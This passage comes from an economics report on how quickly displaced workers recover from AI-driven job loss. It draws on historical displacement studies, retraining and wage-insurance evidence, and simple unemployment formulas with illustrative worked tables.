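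Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, extended the measurement to the whole country with Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or younger who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. They counted a man as displaced if he left in a year when the firm had a mass layoff, meaning that its workforce shrank by at least 30 percent over two years and didn't recover. They then added up his losses over the next twenty years, discounted at 5 percent a year.

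A man who lost his job when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost an average of 1.4 years of his previous earnings, roughly equivalent to earning 11 percent less in each of the next twenty years. When unemployment was above 8 percent, the average loss was 2.8 years of earnings, or roughly 22 percent less in each of those years.

The doubling means the total cost of layoffs depends on when they happen. Suppose AI displaces three million long-serving workers. These averages imply a total loss of 4.2 million years of earnings if employers lay them off gradually while unemployment stays low, and 8.4 million if employers lay them all off while unemployment is above 8 percent. A forecaster who expects AI capabilities to arrive quickly should therefore consider raising the expected loss per worker as well as the number of workers displaced.

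That reasoning has limits. Annual average US unemployment never exceeded 9.7 percent in the years Davis and von Wachter studied, so their estimates don't cover the 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. High unemployment in their data also came from recessions, when nearly all employers were cutting back, whereas in the extreme scenario employers of electricians and care workers are hiring as fast as they can.

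The 1.4-year figure also doesn't apply to every layoff. American employers laid off about 9 million people per quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think many, perhaps most, job losses involve little financial harm. Someone eight months into a call center job has less to lose than someone who has been there for twelve years.

Most of the lasting loss in earnings comes from lower hourly pay. In Washington State, people who lost long-held jobs during the Great Recession earned 16 percent less after five years than comparable workers who kept theirs. In the first year, nearly all of the loss came from working fewer hours. Christopher Huckfeldt notes in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* that hours tend to recover quickly but hourly pay doesn't. He finds that the losses fall mainly on people who have to switch to a lower-skilled occupation, while those who find work in their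 old occupation recover much better.

Unemployment can therefore return to normal while displaced workers are still earning much less than before. Economic models often miss this. Davis and von Wachter tested several standard models of job search, and even the best one produced earnings losses less than a quarter as large as the real ones. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge a similar omission in their model of AI, where an office worker who moves into another kind of work immediately earns the same as everyone else there, with no penalty for lost seniority or skills. The model could predict unemployment correctly and still overestimate displaced workers' incomes.

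### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

Mass layoffs usually eliminate jobs at one firm while other firms still employ people in the same occupation, but automation can eliminate the occupation itself. Around 1920, many American women worked as telephone operators, connecting calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. By 1940, mechanical switches and dial telephones had replaced most local operators in over half of the US network.

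Small and medium-sized cities usually switched to dial service all at once, and the dates depended partly on regional managers' decisions. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare 261 cities that had switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that hadn't. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. The lost jobs were about 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group telephone companies mostly recruited from.

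The researchers traced what happened to the operators by linking their records from one census to the next. Many of the women had married and changed their names, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to match the records. They then compared operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhoods, both in cities that switched and in cities that didn't.

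Ten years later, operators from the cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be working as operators, a reduction of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have been in. These effects might have been larger in a different period, because many women at the time left work when they married, whether or not a machine replaced them.

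Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate didn't fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Much of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

This result is imprecise. The switch removed operator jobs for 0.66 percent of young women, and the estimated effect on their overall employment was a gain of 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43. A loss as large as the original shock is therefore unlikely but possible. The recovery also appears to have been weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had reduced demand, since new work for typists depended on firms wanting more typing.

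The number of telephone operators fell much more slowly nationally than in any one city. The telephone industry's count peaked at about 182,000 in the 1930 census and was still 153,000 in 1940. Over those ten years, the number of young, white, American-born women in the job fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators, mostly older women, rose from 74,000 to 110,000. Automation took nearly a century, according to Feigenbaum and Gross in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, because so much of AT&T's business depended on what operators did.

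### Robots and Chinese imports

In a 2020 study of US local labor markets from 1990 to 2007, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.4 percent. By contrast, Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors found that robots had no effect on total local employment in Germany from 1994 to 2014, because job growth in business services offset the losses in manufacturing.

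German manufacturing workers were no more likely to lose their jobs where robots spread than elsewhere. Most stayed with their employers, and many moved to a different occupation in the same workplace. Factories adjusted by hiring fewer young people. A study of laid-off workers would have found almost no effect from robots, even though young Germans had fewer manufacturing jobs available to them.

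The slowest well-measured recovery followed the rapid growth of Chinese exports in the 1990s and 2000s, which competed with the furniture, clothing and electronics made in some American towns. In a 2013 study, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labor markets from 1990 to 2007. Because falling American demand could also have changed imports, they used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the change that came from China. An extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Few people moved away, and many of those who lost work became unemployed or left the labor force.

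Growth in Chinese imports leveled off around 2010, but the same economists later found that employment rates in the affected places were still depressed in 2019. In a 2025 study with other co-authors, they tracked individual workers through records and found that the number of jobs in these places had more than recovered. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care, education and retail. Most displaced factory workers did not move into them, and many went to people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived.

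Many of the former factory workers in these towns had not recovered by 2019, although a forecaster who looked only at the number of jobs that year would conclude that the towns had recovered in about a decade. These studies also compare places, so they can't measure nationwide effects such as cheaper goods. AI also differs from Chinese imports in that office jobs are spread much more evenly across the country than furniture factories were.

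### Why some transitions wait for a new generation

New entrants to the labor market did much of the adjusting in American telephone service, German manufacturing and the towns that competed with China. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) study when this happens and when existing workers move instead. They compare the spread of electricity and assembly lines in American manufacturing after 1900 with the spread of computers and communications technology in the United States after 1980.

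For each period, they measured how heavily each occupation depended on industries that benefited from the new technology, then tracked men's employment in the more and less exposed occupations over forty years. Exposure here predicts growth because the technology raised demand for the exposed occupations.

| | Manufacturing, from 1900 | Computing, from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| When employment in the exposed occupations grew | Within the first 20 years | Only after 2000 |
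| Relative pay in the early years | Changed little | Rose quickly |
| Who moved into the growing occupations | Younger and older men | Almost entirely younger men |
| Response of men aged 16–29 compared with men aged 30–64 | 21% larger | 124% larger |

Pay in computing jobs rose in the 1980s, well before employment did, so employers already wanted more of these workers and couldn't find them. Slow adoption of computers therefore doesn't explain why the number of computing jobs grew slowly. Adão and colleagues attribute the delay to *skill specificity*, which is how much the skills needed in the growing jobs differ from those workers already have. They scored occupations on their manual, routine and cognitive tasks. The growing manufacturing jobs resembled other work of the time, and a farmhand or laborer could learn them. The growing computing jobs were much less like the jobs that most people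 had in 1980.

When skills are this different, few existing workers switch to the growing occupations, and pay there stays high. High pay encourages young people to learn the skills, but they enter the workforce gradually, so the transition takes about as long as one generation takes to replace another.

The evidence for 1900 is weaker than for 1980 because the researchers had no detailed task data for the earlier period and used modern task scores instead. Still, the pattern matters for forecasts based on early data. *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, an earlier version of the paper, warns that extrapolating from the first years of a slow transition makes its long-run effects on welfare and inequality look worse than they will be, because almost all workers in those years trained for the old economy.

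With AI, displaced workers may have to move in the opposite direction. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, employment shrinks in offices and grows in fields such as construction, repair and care. An accountant who retrains as an electrician has to learn very different skills, which suggests the transition would be slow. Young people could avoid retraining by choosing the trade from the start.

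Adão and colleagues model a technology that improves once and then stays the same, so young people can see which skills will pay. AI systems, however, have been improving every few months. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 has to guess which jobs AI will be able to do in 2031, so a forecaster who expects AI to advance quickly should be less confident that new workers will choose the right skills.

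### Which speeds carry over to AI

The rate at which an occupation can shrink without layoffs carries over most easily from past cases, because it depends mainly on how old the workers are and how often they quit. Suppose the workers' ages are spread evenly between 25 and 65 and employers stop hiring. If workers leave only to retire, the occupation loses one-fortieth of its original workforce each year and halves in twenty years. If 7 percent of the remaining workers leave each year, which is the normal quit rate in Korinek and colleagues' model, it halves in about ten years.

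Forecasters can compare these rates with how fast they expect AI to reduce demand for clerks. The comparison is less reliable in a severe scenario, since clerks are less likely to quit when other offices aren't hiring. It also leaves out young people who would have become clerks, for whom a hiring freeze is as much a loss of work as a layoff.

Past earnings losses are harder to apply to displacement by AI. Estimates from mass layoffs fit an insurer that closes its claims department better than one that cuts its staff by 4 percent a year, and they may be too low even for the closure. A machinist whose factory shut in 1982 could look for machining work elsewhere, but a clerk whose whole occupation is shrinking will probably have to change occupations, and people who move to lower-skilled jobs tend to lose the most. Manning and Aguirre cite research finding that displaced workers who moved to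 more demanding jobs caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did.

Time to a new job is the hardest of the three to generalize from, because it depends on how many employers are hiring at the time. The same kind of worker had re-employment rates of 66 and 49 percent in two different labor markets, so a single historical average is of little use to a forecaster. It is better to use a range and tie each value to the unemployment rate expected in a given scenario.

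AI could be harder to absorb than any of these earlier shocks if it affects many related occupations at once. Telephone operators who lost their jobs could turn to typing, which offered similar pay and was in growing demand. AI that can settle claims can probably also answer customers' emails, process invoices and schedule appointments, so the jobs a displaced clerk would most naturally move to could be shrinking too. AI could also affect many more people. Operators' jobs made up about 2 percent of young women's employment, whereas cognitive occupations account for more than 60 percent of all work in the model of Korinek and colleagues.

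Workers displaced by AI might also find new work more easily than telephone operators did. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that cities eliminated operators more abruptly than employers are likely to eliminate most occupations today, and that few current technologies threaten a single job as common. Mechanical switching also did little to raise productivity elsewhere, while AI might make the whole economy richer and increase demand for other work. AI might even make skills less specific to one occupation, if an assistant lets a former clerk do work that once took years to learn.

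### How adaptable exposed workers are

The workers most exposed to AI are more likely than the factory workers in many older studies to have degrees and savings, and to live in cities with many employers. Manning and Aguirre combined such characteristics into an index of *adaptive capacity*, or how well workers could cope with losing their jobs. The index covers 356 occupations, which employ 96 percent of the US workforce. It gives equal weight to four things: the typical worker's savings minus debts, how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other jobs, how dense its local labor markets are, and the share of its workers who are under 55.

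Occupations more exposed to AI tended to have higher adaptive capacity, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, were in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity.

| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Adaptive capacity (percentile) | Workers |
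|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

Unlike furniture workers, who were concentrated in a few places, these vulnerable workers are widely spread. Their share of local employment was between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in nine out of ten metropolitan and small-city areas. The share was highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

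The index doesn't measure how quickly anyone would find work, and people with high scores could even take longer. People with savings can afford to turn down a bad offer, and Manning and Aguirre cite evidence that they do search for longer. Savings spare them hardship but may not lead to better-paid jobs, since studies of severance pay and unemployment benefits mostly find little or no effect on later wages. Savings are also the part of the index most closely related to AI exposure, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.23 for transferable skills, which means that much of exposed workers' advantage on the index is their ability to pay their bills for longer.

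Studies also differ on how education and age affect displaced workers' losses. One study in the review found that workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for those who hadn't finished high school, perhaps because graduates had more skills valuable only to their old employer. A large Swedish study found smaller losses among the more educated. Jacobson and colleagues found that age made only a slight difference to losses in Pennsylvania, while other work found that older workers lost more than twice as much as younger ones.

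Young workers can switch occupations more easily, but AI may affect them first. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a 2025 study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in which employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations. An index of how well current workers would cope with a layoff doesn't measure the effect on people whom employers never hire, which was also true in the case of the German factories.

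The measure of transferable skills raises a further problem for conditional forecasts. Manning and Aguirre calculate it for each occupation i by comparing its skills with those of every other occupation j:

transferability of i = sum over j of (employment in j × (1 + projected growth of j) × skill similarity of i and j) / sum over j of (employment in j × (1 + projected growth of j))

The growth rates are official projections for 2024 to 2034 and do not change with AI's capabilities. A financial analyst scores well partly because many other office jobs need similar skills, but the same AI might take over some of those jobs too. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that their results may not hold if AI makes whole sets of skills redundant.

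A forecaster could put each scenario's growth rates into the formula, but that would only partly fix the problem. An occupation that shrinks by 20 percent would still keep 80 percent of its weight, even if its employers had stopped hiring. Weighting occupations by expected job openings would come closer to what a displaced worker needs to know.

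## What retraining achieves and how long it takes

A displaced clerk who finds few openings in similar jobs can train for a different occupation. Retraining takes people out of work for the length of the course and, if it succeeds, later puts them in better jobs. A large program could therefore lower the labor force participation rate for a year or two before raising it. To account for retraining, a forecaster needs to know how much more trainees earn, how soon, and how long the new jobs last.

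### Randomized trials of training

Under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998, the US government paid for training and job-search help at local job centers. A similar law has since replaced it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* describes a randomized evaluation in 28 areas, where people enrolled between November 2011 and April 2013. One group could get basic job-search resources, one-on-one help from staff, and funded training. A second could get everything except the funded training, and a third only the basic resources. The restrictions lasted 15 months. A typical trainee in the first group started a course about three months after joining the study and finished it five months later.

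Access to funded training didn't raise earnings within 30 months. The group with access earned slightly less than the second group for about the first 15 months, when more of its members were in class, and then earned about the same. Access to staff help did raise earnings, by $7,100 (20 percent) over 30 months in survey data, or by $3,300 (7 percent) over 36 months in administrative records. People with this access averaged only 27 more minutes of one-on-one help than those without it, though they also attended more workshops and took more skills assessments.

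The training result is weak evidence because many people in the second group found other ways to pay for a course. Over the 30 months, 41 percent of them trained, compared with 50 percent of the group with access to funding. If training had raised each additional trainee's earnings by $1,000 a quarter, average quarterly earnings in the funded group would have been only $90 higher, which would be hard to detect. The evaluators still doubted that gains would appear later, since most trainees had finished well before the study ended and earlier studies that found gains usually found them within three years.

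About one in five people with access to funding who started a course left it early, and only 41 percent of those who trained for a specific occupation found work in it. If 100 clerks enroll in nursing-assistant courses, a forecast of 100 new nursing assistants could therefore be too high by more than a factor of two.

Training designed around a particular industry has done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) examined randomized trials of such programs for low-wage workers. Earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after training, and the gains persisted because participants moved into higher-wage jobs in better-paying industries and occupations. One of these programs, Year Up, takes about a year, divided between classes and an internship. Another, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 people through four providers in Tulsa, New York City and northeast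 Ohio between 2011 and 2013. *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019) reports that the effects of such programs can last beyond two years and sometimes grow after that.

These results don't show what would happen if every displaced office worker enrolled. The programs screen applicants, so the gains apply to people the providers judged likely to benefit. Their workplace-skills training and support services would also be difficult to expand quickly. And a job that improves on low-wage work may still be worse than the one lost by someone who spent fifteen years settling insurance claims.

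### Wage insurance compared with training

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program for people who lost their jobs to international trade, is a closer precedent for helping workers displaced by AI. It pays for training and extends unemployment benefits, but only after a government investigator confirms that trade contributed to the job losses. In a 2018 study, Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose cases happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose cases went to strict ones. Workers who got approval earned about $50,000 more over ten years. But the yearly gain had shrunk to nothing by the end of that period, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the benefits of training last for the rest of a career.

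Workers aged 50 or older could skip the training and receive *wage insurance*, which paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. A machinist who had earned $50,000 and took a $40,000 job could receive up to $5,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses records for 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms to study the program's effects. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people just under 50. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which reduces employment. To correct for this, they subtracted the change they saw at that age among workers whose applications for trade assistance the government had rejected.

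Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years, by which time eligible workers had spent nearly four fewer months out of work. They had also earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. The additional taxes and lower unemployment payments more than covered the cost to the government.

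Wage insurance helped people return to work sooner. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industries or move, and there was no evidence that they settled for worse jobs. A forecast should therefore assume that wage insurance shortens the time to a new job, while successful training raises earnings after a delay.

The comparison workers' main alternative was training and longer unemployment benefits, so some of the difference could come from the time they spent in class, though the researchers' job-search model suggests that this wasn't decisive. A larger uncertainty is whether the results would hold if millions of displaced clerks had wage insurance. They would compete for many of the same openings, so one clerk's faster return to work could delay another's. The results also apply to people close to 50, who have fewer working years left to benefit from a course.

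### Retraining workers from exposed occupations

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) separated people by how exposed their old jobs were to AI, which none of these trials did. It used records of government-funded training from 2012 to 2023, and matched trainees in about 108,000 periods of training with similar people who had received only job-search help. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common trainees from highly exposed occupations.

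In the three quarters after the program, trainees from the more exposed half of occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matched counterparts, a gain of roughly 14 percent. Trainees aiming for another highly exposed occupation gained only about $1,040. The researchers also estimated that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who leave them and retrain tend to move into work that is better paid and more exposed to AI.

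In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and partly to courses that teach skills useful for working with AI.

These gains are much larger than the randomized evaluation would suggest, perhaps partly because caseworkers help decide who gets training. Trainees may have been more motivated or employable than their matches in ways the records don't show. Labor market conditions may also explain some of the difference. The randomized evaluation began when unemployment was near 9 percent, whereas the largest gains in the matched study came when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a training certificate counts for more when employers have to consider people they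 would normally pass over.

If they are right, the benefit of retraining would shrink in the scenarios where AI displaces the most people. But a 2018 review of more than 200 evaluations by David Card and co-authors found suggestive evidence that employment programs work better when jobs are scarce. So a forecaster should try both a higher and a lower return to training in a high-unemployment scenario.

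The matched study is also limited because it followed people for only three quarters after they left the program, and its main estimates cover only those with earnings in every quarter. Co-author Karen Ni cautioned in the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the sample is mostly lower-income displaced workers and that the results don't apply to everyone. A laid-off financial analyst, for example, might gain less from the same course or need a much longer one.

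### How long the new job has to last

Whether a course is worth taking depends on when AI can do the job it leads to. The basic calculation is

payback period = (pay given up during the course + tuition) / extra pay per year afterward

Suppose a displaced clerk could take a $36,000 job immediately, a $42,000 job after a five-month course, or a $54,000 job after a two-year course. The extra $6,000 a year from the short course is close to the first estimate by Hyman and colleagues. The other numbers are invented.

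To allow for automation, suppose there is the same chance each year that AI eliminates the new job, after which she returns to $36,000 work. If L is the job's expected life in years and T is the length of the course, then

expected net gain = extra pay per year × L × e^(−T/L) − total cost

The term e^(−T/L) is the chance that the job still exists when she finishes the course.

| | Five-month course | Two-year course |
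|---|---|---|
| Pay given up | $15,000 | $72,000 |
| Tuition | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Extra pay per year | $6,000 | $18,000 |
| Payback period after finishing | 3.3 years | 6.8 years |
| Expected net gain if L is 10 years | $38,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected net gain if L is 5 years | $8,000 | −$62,000 |
| Expected net gain if L is 3 years | −$4,000 | −$94,000 |

If she started the two-year course in January 2027, she would finish in January 2029 and would not recover its costs until late 2035. With the short course, she would break even in late 2030. If the government paid the tuition, she would break even by January 2033 with the two-year course or by the end of 2029 with the short one, but taxpayers would bear the rest of the risk. The table also leaves out interest and retirement. At an interest rate of 3 percent, the two-year course would lose money even if the new job had an expected life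 of ten years.

How long a job lasts depends on how long employers take to adopt an AI capability, as well as on when it arrives. A graduate who hasn't yet been hired could have less time than someone already in the job, since employers may stop hiring before they lay anyone off.

Earlier AI arrival can also make retraining more valuable. The calculation assumes that the $36,000 job will always be available, but AI might eliminate that job before the one she retrains for. If the $36,000 job disappeared in January 2029 and left her with no other work, the two-year course would be worth the full $54,000 a year from then on, and its payback period would fall from 6.8 to 2.3 years. The value of retraining therefore depends on how long the new job lasts compared with the work she could get without the course. This fits the finding that exposed workers gained most by moving into less exposed occupations.

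Wage insurance requires less foresight than retraining. It supplements a worker's pay in whatever lower-paid job they find, so nobody has to guess in 2027 which occupations will be hiring in 2029. However, it doesn't help people who can't find a job.

### What economists expect from a large program

Karger and colleagues asked survey respondents to estimate the effects of a specific retraining program. People who left jobs in industries at high risk of automation would get up to $25,000 a year for approved courses, for up to two years, along with career counseling and up to $5,000 to move for training. People still working in those industries could spend up to half their working hours on training at 90 percent of their usual pay, and the government would cover part of the cost through tax credits. A 0.5 percent payroll tax would fund the program.

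The median economist expected the program to raise labor force participation in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points, or by 1 point if AI progress was rapid. One point is about 2.76 million people and would offset a little less than half of the 2.2-point gap between their slow and rapid forecasts for 2030. They expected the program to add 0.1 points to annual economic growth, or 0.2 points with rapid progress. About 72 percent favored it and 20 percent opposed it, but the median economist gave only a 10 percent chance that the United States would adopt such a program by the end of 2026.

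The survey also covered a more generous form of unemployment insurance that included wage insurance, and the median economist expected it to have no effect on participation. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for workers over 50. The proposal would also have paid unemployed people 75 percent of their previous salary for up to 18 months, and many economists thought this would discourage them from looking for work.

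Several economists doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid AI progress. One described a future in which "human skill levels cease to be the primary driver of output", and another expected any effect on participation to be small compared with the number of jobs lost. The program's schedule supports their concern, because a panel of economists would update the list of high-risk industries every two years. If the length of tasks that AI can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold between updates.

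The program might also be too small. Americans earn more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so a 0.5 percent tax would raise around $60 billion. That would pay for about 2.4 million people to train for a year at the full $25,000, with nothing left for the program's other costs. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment rises by about 8 percentage points, or nearly 14 million people.

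Timing would also limit the effect in 2030. Someone who lost a job in early 2029 and began a two-year course would still be studying in 2030, and would usually be outside the labor force. The program could raise participation by then only if it used short courses, trained people before they lost their jobs, or displacement began by about 2027.

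## Combining arrival dates and adjustment speeds into one forecast

A forecaster can calculate an unemployment figure from an arrival date and a speed of re-employment. The model of Korinek and colleagues does this in more detail, but it has so many components that it is hard to see which assumption changed the result. The version below is simple enough to recompute by hand. Its inputs are round numbers for illustration, not estimates of what AI will do.

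### How many people are between jobs

Suppose AI displaces a share s of the labor force evenly over D years, and each displaced worker takes an average of τ (tau) years to find work. Each year, s / D of the labor force loses a job. After a while, people find work as fast as others lose it, and the number out of work settles at the yearly inflow times the average search:

extra unemployment approaches s × τ / D

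By the same arithmetic, if 60 people enter a shop every hour and each stays ten minutes, about ten are inside at any moment. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Evolution of Employment and Unemployment in Australia* applies this calculation to a whole country, defining the steady unemployment rate as the rate at which people become unemployed times the average time they stay unemployed.

If AI displaces 10 percent of the labor force, the formula gives these increases in the unemployment rate:

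| | Search takes three months | Search takes eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement over ten years | 0.25 points | 0.67 points |
| Displacement over two years | 1.25 points | 3.33 points |

Both search times come from the survey by Korinek and colleagues. They told respondents that a normal job search takes about three months, and the median estimate for a worker displaced by AI was about eight. In their own model, 23 percent of unemployed people find a job each month, so a normal search averages 4.3 months. Using that figure instead of three months would raise the 1.25 points in the table to 1.8.

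The formula requires the average search time of everyone who loses a job, including those who find another within a week. Published figures often cover only people unemployed on the survey date, and long searches are overrepresented among them. In Australia, the unemployment rate fell by more than four percentage points between 1983 and 1989, but the average time unemployed people had been out of work rose from 37.9 to 45.7 weeks because those with short searches had found jobs and were no longer counted.

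Some published forecasts have the same form. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) forecasts that AI will displace 6 to 7 percent of workers and, if the displacement takes ten years, raise the unemployment rate by 0.6 percentage points. If displacement is spread evenly over those years, the formula gives the same increase when displaced workers take ten months to a year to find new jobs. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs later raised the displaced share to 9 percent, or 15 million people, and still expected an increase of less than one point in any year. With an 11-month job search, the formula would give 0.8 points.

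### The build-up over time

Unemployment takes time to reach the level in the table. If a displaced worker has the same chance of finding a job every month, however long the search has already lasted, then t years after displacement begins

extra unemployment = (s × τ / D) × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

This holds until displacement ends at year D. From then on, extra unemployment is its level at year D times e^(−(t − D)/τ).

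When searches average eight months, unemployment gets 78 percent of the way to its final level in one year and 95 percent in two. If displacement lasts two years, unemployment therefore reaches 3.2 points by the end, slightly short of its final level of 3.33. If every search took exactly eight months, unemployment would instead rise in a straight line and reach 3.33 points after eight months. The path depends on how much search lengths vary, although the final level depends only on their average.

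Actual unemployment rates are often some way from their steady level. Elsby, Hobijn and Sahin (2008) found this in many of the fourteen rich countries they compared in *Unemployment Dynamics in the OECD*, and had to allow for it.

### Why searches lengthen when many people are searching

If τ is fixed, faster displacement puts more people out of work at once but doesn't change the total time people spend unemployed. Ten percent of the US labor force is about 17 million people. If each is unemployed for eight months, together they lose about 11 million years of work, whether AI displaces them over two years or ten.

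*Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (Faster, Please!, 2026) reports that Goldman's projected increase of about 0.6 points doubles to 1.2 if adoption is faster or AI displaces more labor than past technologies did, and reaches 2.4 in a combined downside case. The formula would produce the same doubling and quadrupling if each change doubled the yearly inflow and τ stayed the same. If searches also lengthened, the increase in the combined case would exceed 2.4 points.

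Job searches would probably take longer. According to Briggs, the US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. To absorb 17 million displaced workers over ten years, employers would have to create about 6 percent more jobs each year than usual. Over two years, they would have to create 28 percent more.

Employers don't seem to respond that strongly. Mercan, Schoefer and Sedláček (2021), in *A Congestion Theory of Unemployment Fluctuations*, looked at bursts of job losses that didn't coincide with a change in productivity. After such a burst, vacancies per unemployed person fell and stayed low, so firms weren't creating enough jobs to match the extra searchers. More unemployed people do find jobs in recessions. The number finding jobs was 20 percent higher in 2009 than in 2005, but so many more were looking that each one's chances were worse. Mercan and colleagues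 think new hires crowd one another. In their model, a 10 percent increase in hires from unemployment makes those hires 7.6 percent less productive, which discourages firms from creating more jobs for them.

*Unemployment Dynamics, Duration and Equilibrium* reached a compatible conclusion for Britain, that large increases in how long people stayed unemployed were mostly a response to high unemployment rather than its main cause.

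One way to make τ depend on the number of searchers comes from Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*. He assumes that instructors, course places and other help for displaced workers are limited, so only so many people can move into new work each year:

people finding work per year = Z × (1 − e^(−U / (Z × τ₀)))

Here U is the share of the workforce that is searching, Z is the largest share that can move into new work in a year, and τ₀ is the average search time when there is no queue. A search takes about τ₀ when few people are searching, but searches get longer as more people join and the share moving into new work each year approaches Z.

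The next table applies this formula to the displacement of 10 percent of the labor force over two years. It assumes that an uncrowded job search takes eight months, that capacity is Levy Yeyati's reference value of 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, and that nobody stops looking for work.

| Time since displacement began | Extra unemployment, search fixed at eight months | Extra unemployment, limited capacity |
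|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 1 year | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 2 years (displacement ends) | 3.2 points | 6.0 points |
| 3 years | 0.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 4 years | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |

If displacement takes two years, the average search lasts about 18 months instead of eight. If displacement takes ten years and capacity is the same, the average search lasts only about ten months, and extra unemployment settles at 0.84 points. Peak extra unemployment is therefore about seven times as high when displacement takes two years as when it takes ten, compared with a little under five times as high when τ is fixed.

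The exact numbers deserve little weight. Nobody has measured Z, and Levy Yeyati chose the shape of the curve rather than estimating it. The survey respondents who expected an eight-month search may already have allowed for crowding, in which case the table counts it twice. But any limit on hiring would make speed matter more than the simple formula suggests.

A limit also means that each layoff harms people other than the worker laid off. In Levy Yeyati's model, one more displaced worker at the peak of a slow transition costs others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. If the displacement happens five years later, the cost is 0.46 years, partly because he discounts later losses. A firm deciding when to automate has no reason to count that cost, so it may lay people off when waiting would be better for society.

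Displaced workers may also have to compete with AI for their next job. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a small labor market in which AI systems apply for the same openings as people and cost 70 percent as much. The unemployment rate starts 8.3 percentage points above its level without AI. This gap peaks at 9.1 points, narrows to 2.9 by the middle of the simulation, and widens again to 4.5 by the end. About 94 percent of dismissed workers find another job at some point, but the gap never closes because AI systems keep filling openings. In the simple formula, by contrast, extra unemployment always fades to zero once displacement stops.

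### Adding the arrival date

Now suppose displacement starts two years after the capability arrives and lasts five years. AI again displaces 10 percent of the labor force, or 2 percent a year, and τ is fixed at eight months. A forecaster thinks the capability has a 30 percent chance of arriving at the start of 2028, a 40 percent chance of arriving at the start of 2035, and a 30 percent chance of arriving after 2045. She wants to make a forecast for the start of 2032.

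If the AI arrives in 2028, displacement begins in 2030 and has been under way for two years. Extra unemployment is 2 × 0.667 × (1 − e^(−3)), or about 1.3 points. If it arrives in 2035 or after 2045, displacement hasn't started and extra unemployment is zero. The average is 0.3 × 1.3, or about 0.4 points. The same calculation works for other years:

| Start of year | Arrival in 2028 (30%) | Arrival in 2035 (40%) | Arrival after 2045 (30%) | Average |
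|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2034 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2036 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2039 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2041 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2043 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

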